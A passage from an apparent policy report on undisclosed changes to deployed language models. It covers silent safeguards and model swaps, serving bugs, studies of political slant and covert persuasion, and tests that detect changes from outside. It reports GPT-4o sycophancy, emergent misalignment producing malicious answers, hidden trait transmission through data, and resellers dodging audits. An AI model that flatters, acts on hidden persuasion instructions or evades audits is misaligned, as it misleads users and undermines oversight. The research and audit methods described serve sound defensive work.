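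Unlike the others, one safeguard could weaken or alter Fable 5's answer without telling the user when a request appeared to involve certain work on building advanced language models, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, objected on launch day that this "could silently damage all sorts of work". The policy was thus public almost immediately, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the safeguard had caused it. On 11 June Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly switch these requests to Opus 4.8.

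Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a random sample of 500 requests would have had about an 86% chance of containing no affected requests. Requests of this kind come mostly from AI researchers, so a benefits agency would probably never have triggered the safeguard, while a government laboratory that tests or builds models might have triggered it often.

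On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 with immediate effect. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. No notice clause could have given customers a month's warning of the suspension. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. An agency that had tested the model on 10 June would have needed to test it again, even though its name was the same.

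Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* records a later update to the biology classifier, made on 6 August 2026 for Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds "to follow". For a time, two agencies could send the same biology question to the same named model and get answers from different models, depending on their supplier. The classifiers also check files and search results, so a document in an agency's own collection can trigger a switch. On the programming interface, a blocked request stops with a coded reason unless the customer has set up automatic substitution.

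### Faults that developers took weeks to find

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three faults in its serving systems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the software selected lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

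Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, and three overlapping faults caused users to see different symptoms at different times. Customers learned of an investigation in September. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that the company had identified the causes and put fixes in place. Anthropic published a full technical account on 17 September, about six weeks after the problems began. Pinning a version probably gave little protection, because pinning only keeps the weights unchanged, and these faults were in the software and machines that run them.

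Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The four-day word limit in April was the last of three changes behind a run of complaints. Each change affected different users at different times, so they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. It told users through a message inside the product and later made the setting easier to find. Although users could switch back, most kept the new default, and many complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

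On 26 March Anthropic introduced the fault that was hardest to find. To save money, it meant the software to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug made the software do so again at every later turn of the session. The assistant kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and seemed forgetful. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviews and several kinds of test, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

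Customers who kept records could support their complaints with evidence. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are the assistant's requests to read files, edit them or run programs. InfoQ (2026) reports that she found a shift from researching a problem first to editing straight away. Anthropic's account, published on 23 April, does not confirm everything in her audit, but the symptoms match closely. Anthropic did not say what share of users the changes affected. None of the three changes affected customers using the programming interface.

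### What the developer knew, and what a duty could reach

The table sorts the cases by what the developer knew when each change took effect. "Announced" means announced before that day, since same-day notice leaves a buyer no time to prepare.

| What the developer knew | Case | Share affected | When customers heard | Pinned versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and announced | GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT, February 2026 | Everyone still using it there | In advance | Spared |
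| Planned and announced | Codex requests sent to GPT-5.2, February 2026 | Not published | General warning at launch; no message for each switch at first | Error planned instead of a switch |
| Planned and announced | Fable 5's visible fallback, June 2026 | Under 5% of sessions | At launch and at each switch | No automatic switch |
| Planned and unannounced | Gemini 03-25 redirected, May 2025 | Users of the paid preview | Same day, in a blog post | Dated name redirected; Vertex reportedly spared |
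| Planned and unannounced | Older ChatGPT models withdrawn, August 2025 | Consumer accounts, as GPT-5 reached them | Same day | Probably spared |
| Planned and unannounced | ChatGPT's wider safety router, September 2025 | Not published | After users found it | Unclear |
| Planned and unannounced | Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, March 2026 | Users who kept the default | Same day, in the product | Spared |
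| Planned and unannounced | Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | About 0.03% of traffic | Policy public at launch; no message for each case | Unclear |
| Unintended side effect | GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | Not published | Within days of the rollback | Probably spared |
| Undetected fault | Claude serving faults, August 2025 | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | About five weeks after they began | Probably not spared |
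| Undetected fault | Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Sessions resumed after an hour; share not published | Four weeks after it began | Spared |

A duty to give advance notice could have covered every planned change. OpenAI and Google chose the dates on which they withdrew or redirected models, and nothing in their accounts suggests an emergency. OpenAI could also have described the wider trigger for its safety router before switching it on. But a general announcement about a router is not enough for an agency that has to explain a particular answer, because the agency must also know which model wrote it. For that purpose, a label on each response would be more useful than a month's notice.

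OpenAI could have given advance notice of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it could not have warned agencies about the flattery because it did not know about it. An agency told of a new training signal from user ratings might have rerun its own tests, but these would have caught the problem only if they included questions in which the user was wrong and wanted agreement. OpenAI's own launch tests had none. A duty to report afterwards fits this case better. The June 2026 draft of the GSA clause gave contractors seven days to report a harmful change after identifying it. Counted from 27 April, the deadline would have been 4 May, and OpenAI published its full explanation on 2 May. With such a report, an agency could recheck the answers its staff had received between 24 and 29 April.

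The same seven-day deadline would have required Anthropic to report sooner in 2026. It had fixed the deleted-reasoning bug by 10 April, so a report would have been due by 17 April, six days before the company published one. This assumes the fault was serious enough to count as material, which a vendor might dispute when the model still works and only some sessions are affected.

Neither kind of notice could have helped before Anthropic found its faults, because the company had nothing specific to report. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives a vendor no reason to find faults sooner, and may make a cautious manager slower to declare that scattered complaints amount to a real fault. A contract could address this by requiring the vendor to run a fixed set of tests on the live service every week, or by starting the deadline period when complaints reach a stated level. The agency could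 also run its own tests, which statistical methods for detecting changes from outside make more practical. But in both of Anthropic's cases, users reported problems before the company's tests detected them, so a government that wants early warning would benefit from keeping its own logs and giving its staff somewhere to report bad answers.

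## Experiments on how far prompts and fine-tuning shift opinions

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show that prompt edits and new versions can alter a deployed model's answers. Experiments are better for finding out how large such changes usually are and whether they affect readers, because researchers can change one thing and keep the rest the same.

### System prompts and stated positions

The effect of a political instruction depends heavily on the model. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom. They compared each model's answers when the system prompt told it to act as a left-wing political consultant and as a right-wing one. Most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma 2, a small Google model, shifted clearly on both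 kinds of question. Adding nine specific policy positions to the prompt made little difference.

The researchers shifted the models' answers more by putting four political questions, each with an answer from one side, in the user's message before the test question. The shifts were large, especially on economic questions in larger and newer models. An agency's own message templates might therefore influence political answers more than a label in the vendor's system prompt.

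Other experiments found more movement. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested personas, which are descriptions of a character for the model to adopt. It reports that right-wing authoritarian personas moved every tested model in the intended direction. Left-libertarian personas had mixed effects on the economic answers of smaller models. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared direct questions with four other ways of prompting. Mistral's stance changed on 19 of 24 issues, and Grok-3-mini was the most stable.

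Bianchi's weak results come mostly from small or older models, and a bare label such as "left" is a cruder instruction than xAI's lines about which sources Grok should distrust. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge an edit by its wording alone. The same sentence could have almost no effect on one version of a model and a large effect on the next, so a vendor could change the political answers by replacing the model, even if it kept the old prompt.

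### Fine-tuning on partisan text

Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, used 52,304 articles that exist in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia. They fine-tuned one copy of each of two Qwen3 models on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions. Simulated users with different politics then argued with each copy for five turns. Other language models judged whether the copy accepted the user's argument, and people checked a sample of those judgements.

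After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model accepted arguments from left-leaning users 13.1 percentage points more often than arguments from right-leaning users. After training on Grokipedia, it accepted arguments from left-leaning users 1.2 points less often than those from right-leaning users. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. Because the researchers kept the users, prompts and debate format the same, the difference almost certainly comes from the training text. The result does not show how Grok behaves, since xAI trains Grok differently.

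*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that only two to three dozen pairs of instructions and answers can shift a model's political alignment. One person could write that many in a day. A rule that required notice only above a minimum amount of training data would probably exempt some of the changes that buyers most want to hear about.

### Weaknesses of political questionnaires

Many of these studies rely on the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements that the model must agree or disagree with. The test's website turns the answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four small models on eight datasets, four political and four neutral, and collected 2,693 test results. The political text changed the scores significantly in 24 of 32 comparisons,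 and the neutral text did so in 26.

The researchers point out that people do not usually change their politics after reading neutral text. Either the test measures something other than politics, or almost any fine-tuning changes a model's political answers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a buyer who sees a changed score cannot conclude that the developer trained the model on political material.

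Question wording also affects the results. Kamal and colleagues found that rewording the prompt often changed the scores. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed the meaning of their questions, most models' answers shifted in unexpected directions. They suspected that the training data had included similar questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) contrasts questionnaire answers with a test on 48 real Swiss referendums, in which models voted like moderates.

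Total scores can also hide large changes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. The models looked moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on some topics offset opposite positions on others. A developer could move a model to the right on taxes and to the left on abortion and barely change its average, much as xAI's edits of July 2025 moved Grok in both directions. An agency that reruns its own test questions after a change should therefore compare the answers one by one.

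### Why the developer's purpose is a poor trigger

Training meant for other purposes can also change a model's values. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated questions. A contract that requires notice only when a developer means to change a model's values would not cover such changes.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including calls for human eradication. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither did training on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Describing the training data only as "insecure code" would therefore not have told a buyer what to expect.

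*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), a study from OpenAI, found the same thing after training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One copy of GPT-4o, trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance, listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a careless data supplier is more likely to miss subtle errors.

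The effect can be large in other models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a reviewer would have seen only numbers in the data.

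Ordinary commercial training probably rarely goes this badly wrong, since most of these researchers chose or generated bad data on purpose. Wang and colleagues found that data written by people caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. They could also reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code by training the model on about 200 harmless examples.

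Models also vary widely in how much fine-tuning changes their behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. Both figures are somewhat uncertain, because Ministral also became less capable, which may account for part of its score, and the training method left much of Qwen's network untouched.

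They also compared their measure with the short test of eight open questions that most researchers use. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on the short test on average, but discrimination had risen by 0.18. A vendor that ran only the short test could therefore honestly report no change.

If a clause covered only training meant to alter values, a developer could shift a model's opinions by accident and owe no notice. A better trigger would be replacing the weights, or a measured change in the model's answers to an agreed set of questions. Intent could also serve as an additional trigger, because a developer that sets out to change a model's political answers knows its plan before anyone has test results.

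### Biased assistants in short experiments

A change in a model's answers matters less if nobody is influenced by them. In short experiments, people usually are.

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans. In one task, each participant played a mayor dividing spare city funds between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants proposed a split, sent it to a chatbot for comment and exchanged at least three messages with it before making a final decision. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and hidden text before each message gave it a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant.

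On average, Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. Noticing the bias did not reduce its effect. The biased versions also changed opinions in a second task, on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, though not in every group. The supposedly neutral chatbot moved both parties in a liberal direction on liberal-leaning topics, so a model without an added slant is not necessarily a neutral baseline.

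Writing assistants can have a similar influence. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People who used an assistant biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote alone.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. A plain list of the same arguments shifted opinions less.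 Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words.

The second experiment tested GPT-4 on 1,097 people, whose opinions the researchers had recorded weeks earlier. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. About three-quarters of the people who received AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias made no difference, so if an agency merely forwards a vendor's notice to its staff as a caution, the staff may be influenced just as much as before. The agency would need to use the notice to retest the system, change its settings or stop using it for some work.

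Aldahoul and colleagues had American voters discuss a policy issue with a language model, and in some conversations a prompt told the model to argue for one side. That instruction shifted attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with conversations without it. The researchers found no persuasive effect from the same models without the instruction, and they could rule out even the smallest effect they had decided beforehand to treat as meaningful. On this evidence, a prompt edit that tells a model to argue a case is more likely to change users' minds than a modest drift in the positions the model states when asked.

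A version change could also alter how persuasive a product is. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. These differences are between companies' models, so successive versions from one developer may differ less.

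### Eight weeks of covert argument

In short experiments, researchers can ensure that participants discuss the topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

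For 1,422 people, the researchers added a confidential instruction to the chatbot's system prompt. The instruction was to argue briefly against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening, but at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. The researchers paid everyone to hold at least ten conversations a week.

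Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. By that measure, the covert argument shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 95% confidence interval for the covert argument's effect on the vote runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

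The table gives the results in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers differ. It includes an earlier trial in which the researchers paid the same pool of participants to discuss social media. Some unknowingly used a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably, and the others used one instructed to be balanced.

| Test by Velez and colleagues | People analysed | Shift in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
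|---|---|---|---|
| Covert argument over eight weeks, everyone in the group | 2,566 | 0.034 | About 0 to 0.069 |
| The same, estimated for people who received the argument | 2,566 | 0.068 | 0 to 0.136 |
| Assigned conversation about social media, slanted chatbot | 2,922 | 0.168 | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 1,406 | 0.36 | 0.305 to 0.412 |

The covert effect was weak partly because people seldom talked about anything relevant. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

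Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect. The instruction raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of roughly 0.07 for those people, still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also short. Sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

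Secrecy alone does not seem to make persuasion weak. The biased autocomplete was covert too, and it moved opinions by nearly half a point, about as much as Velez's open conversation. But everyone in the autocomplete experiment was writing about the chosen topic, and most saw many arguments for one side. The researchers also measured opinions soon afterwards, when any effect was probably near its peak. In the social media trial, the shift fell from 0.168 to 0.101 three weeks later.

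The social media trial is probably a better guide to government work than the eight-week result, because an official's job also determines the topic. A housing officer might ask about benefits in most conversations, so an instruction that slanted answers about benefits would apply far more often than the one about basic income did. A covert edit on subjects outside the agency's work would probably do little to change staff opinions.

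Velez's covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it, so a company that slants its product may lose customers. Government staff usually have less freedom to switch, because somebody else chose the product. A determined company might go further than these researchers, who studied one topic, kept their instruction deliberately restrained and did not train the models to persuade. But they chose a topic on which they expected opinions to move easily, so a covert campaign on abortion or immigration might shift opinions even less.

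### Officials who rely on a model's advice

These experiments on people all tested members of the public. None observed caseworkers using a language model while deciding real cases, so applying the results to officials involves some guesswork.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises reviews of older kinds of automated advice in aviation, medicine and the military, which give some reason for concern. People tend to accept such advice without checking it (automation bias), especially when they have a lot to think about. A caseworker with a long queue is in a similar position. A language model also explains its advice fluently, which can make the advice seem more credible.

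Officials may follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) considered this "selective adherence", as well as automation bias, in a study of public-sector decisions cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If officials do this with language models, a small slant against one group of applicants could affect some officials' decisions more than others', and an average across the whole office would understate the influence on the officials most affected.

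An experiment on simple judgements gives a rough idea of how often people defer to AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI system's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the system disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. Benefits officers might defer less often because they have rules, training and case files, or more often if the rules are complicated and checking takes an hour.

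### Biased text that persuades nobody

A slanted model can affect government decisions without changing any official's opinions. If a model summarises 300 pages of evidence for a minister and leaves out most of the objections, the minister decides on incomplete information. The official who forwards the summary may not notice the slant, even if they would disagree with it, because they would have to read the original to see what was left out.

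Elbouanani and colleagues' work suggests a subtler problem with summaries. Before the encyclopedia training, they tested the models with simulated users who defended the same position using different political reasoning. A left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because it extends the power of the state. After adjustment for other differences, the models were 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-leaning user's argument. If a department used such a model to summarise responses to a public consultation, the summary might give some citizens' reasons more weight than others', and new training could reverse that preference before the next consultation.

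People seeking eligibility advice may have no firm opinion to change. Suppose the benefits agency's chatbot answers 20,000 questions a month, and after an edit it omits a hardship exception from 2% of its answers. That would be 400 incomplete answers a month. Some of the people who received them would not apply, so the agency would have no refused claims from them to review.

Drafting carries a similar risk. Officials often edit a first draft without questioning its structure, so a model's list of options, and their order, may survive into the final policy. The participants who played mayors in Fisher's experiment made their own proposals before they consulted the chatbot, and still shifted several points of the budget afterwards. An official who starts from the model's draft has no earlier proposal to compare it with. To find out whether a change in the model had affected its drafts, an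 agency would have to compare drafts from before and after the change, because a survey of staff opinions might show no difference.

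## Detecting undisclosed changes from outside

An agency that suspects a change in its model can test for one without waiting for the vendor to report it. Staff can save the model's answers to a set of questions and compare them with later answers. If such tests were good enough, governments might not need a notice duty. Researchers have made them far cheaper and more sensitive since 2023, but a test that reliably detects a change may still reveal nothing about the model's values.

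### A dispute about prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They first asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected GPT-4 was getting worse and took the result as confirmation.

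Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", both usually without doing the division.

They also distinguished capability (what a model can do with a suitable prompt) from behaviour (what it does with a particular one). A model gets its capabilities mainly from its long and expensive initial training, while developers adjust its behaviour often and cheaply by fine-tuning. In their view, the test showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

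Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. On the expanded test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The addition fixed the worst flaw, but it doesn't settle how much ability GPT-4 lost, because about two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range are even or end in 5, and a model can identify those as composite from the last digit. Narayanan and Kapoor had left such numbers out.

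For a government buyer, behaviour matters more than capability, because an applicant who gets a wrong answer is not helped by the model's ability to answer correctly under a different prompt. But the dispute shows the risk of unbalanced questions. If agreeing with a statement always counts as the left-wing answer, a model that becomes more agreeable will appear to have moved left. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer opinion surveys. An agency that counted only slanted answers might record those refusals as an improvement in balance.

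### Comparing two piles of answers

Chen and colleagues knew that their two versions differed, because OpenAI offered both by date. A buyer looking for an undisclosed change doesn't know whether there is one, or when to look. The buyer can ask the same questions on a schedule, but models usually generate text partly at random, so even an unchanged model's answers vary. Frequent testing with long question sets is also expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

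A two-sample test separates real change from ordinary variation. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from a trusted copy of a model, and the same number from the service under test. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and counted the positions where they matched. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should match about as often as answers within one set.

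The computer then shuffled the answers between the piles many times and recalculated the difference each time. These results show how large a difference chance alone produces. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester can conclude, at the 5% significance level, that the two sources differ.

In simulations, the test detected changes such as watermarking or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) a median 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time, even though the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. An agency therefore doesn't have to guess the subject of the training to detect it.

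In summer 2024 the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one model offered by one company. Eleven gave different answers from the Llama weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as a different model would have.

Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so the researchers had a trusted copy. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a trusted copy of GPT or Claude. An agency can instead compare the service's current answers with ones it collected earlier, which would show whether the service has changed since then but not whether it was the right model in the first place. If the model is downloadable, a tester can also use the test described in *DiFR* (2025), which finds where each word from the service ranks among the trusted copy's likely choices. If the models match, the ranks spread evenly.

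### Hourly checks for pennies

Before writing each token, a model calculates a probability for every token it could choose. Some services return the highest of these probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent services the single letter "x" every hour, asked for one token back and recorded the probabilities. The probabilities vary slightly because other customers' requests share the same machines, so the researchers looked for changes by comparing the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24.

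In tests on models the researchers had altered themselves, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and makes much smaller changes to the model. This is a weakness here because a developer could use LoRA to shift a model's opinions.

The researchers then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected models with published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints and one on 14 xAI endpoints. They set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and nobody knows how many real changes they missed as a result.

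The method also depends on what the provider allows. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began refusing one-token requests for its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own interface.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed the need for probabilities in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for "border inputs", short prompts that leave two tokens almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts produce the same first token every time. A border input sometimes produces one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other, because tiny rounding differences decide the tie. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model produces the same token every time.

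When the researchers compared altered and unaltered models, the altered one got the higher score 87% of the time after a single step of fine-tuning. They then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider Together AI had redirected the name of a small Mistral model to a larger model.

The study found no border inputs for about a fifth of the endpoints it searched. It also left out expensive endpoints, so its count is weak evidence of how often the leading models that governments buy change without notice.

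### Checking what a reseller supplies

A reseller can save money by supplying a cheaper model under the name of an expensive one. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect this and found most easy to defeat. Software trained to recognise a model's style did no better than chance at telling quantised models from the originals. Asking the model its name failed when the system prompt specified a different one. Gao's test stopped working when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised model. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model.

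More recent tests are much better at catching a complete swap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs even between models from the same developer. The researchers asked 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, five such questions 50 times each, and tried every model as a substitute for every other. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time.

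The same test often raises an alarm when the model is genuine but its settings have changed. With small changes, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time after moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lower case. This sensitivity is useful for detecting secret prompt edits, but a buyer should be more careful about using the test to accuse a reseller of fraud. *KBF* (2026), which proposes another test of resellers, treats false alarms as the most important error because accusing an honest provider is harmful.

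These simple prompts would not reveal routing that depends on a prompt's subject, such as ChatGPT's safety router, so an agency also needs some test questions that resemble its real traffic.

| Source | What the tester compares | Requests per check | Cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Whole passages of text | 200 to 250 | Under $1 per audit | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
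| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | Probabilities of the first token | 1, every hour | $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices | 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints in over four months |
| Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | First token after border inputs | Usually 15 | $0.52 a year, if hourly | 8 changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days |
| Miao and colleagues, 2026 | Choices from short lists | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Over 99.5% correct verdicts for four models |

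### How many answers a test of values needs

The cheap tests work because almost any change to a model's weights slightly alters all its output. New server software can also alter the output slightly, so an alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed. To find out whether the model has become more slanted, an agency has to collect answers to contested questions from before and after the suspected change, have someone mark them for slant, and compare the share of slanted answers. This takes many more answers than most people would guess.

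A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is the share of slanted answers before the change and *p*₂ is the share after it. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

Suppose slanted answers rise from 10% to 15%. The part in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared difference is 0.05² = 0.0025. Dividing gives 87, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 680 answers before the change and 680 after it. Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. For a rise from 10% to 12%, the squared difference is 0.0004, and the agency needs about 3,800 answers in each period.

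The benefits agency described earlier had only 100 contested questions, and staff judged three of the answers slanted. With a sample that small, it could reliably detect a change only if the slanted share rose from 3% to about 14%. Comparing the old and new answers to each question would help somewhat, because each question then has its own baseline.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, and ten answers to one question are not. If the model slants its first answer about rent control, it will probably slant the other nine. Suppose the agency reaches 680 answers by asking 68 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The standard correction divides 680 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 124 independent answers. Repetition makes the result more precise for those 68 questions, but it's a poor substitute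 for asking about more subjects. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found something similar with border inputs, where five prompts used ten times each worked better than one prompt used 50 times.

Testing many topics raises the chance of a false alarm. If an agency tests 20 separate topics at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰). The usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues did this when they combined results from three sets of prompts. With 20 topics, each test would use a 0.25% level, and detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would require about 1,300 answers per topic in each period instead of 680.

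Frequent checking also produces false alarms. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 a year on a model that never changed. This is why Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues reported a change only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The grading also has to stay the same. If another language model grades the answers, the agency should use a pinned version, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the product. Human graders should not know which period each answer came from.

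The agency could sensibly run a cheap check every hour and save the more expensive values test for when that check raises an alarm. It would still need to run the values test occasionally without an alarm, in case the cheap check missed a small LoRA update.

### Hidden aims

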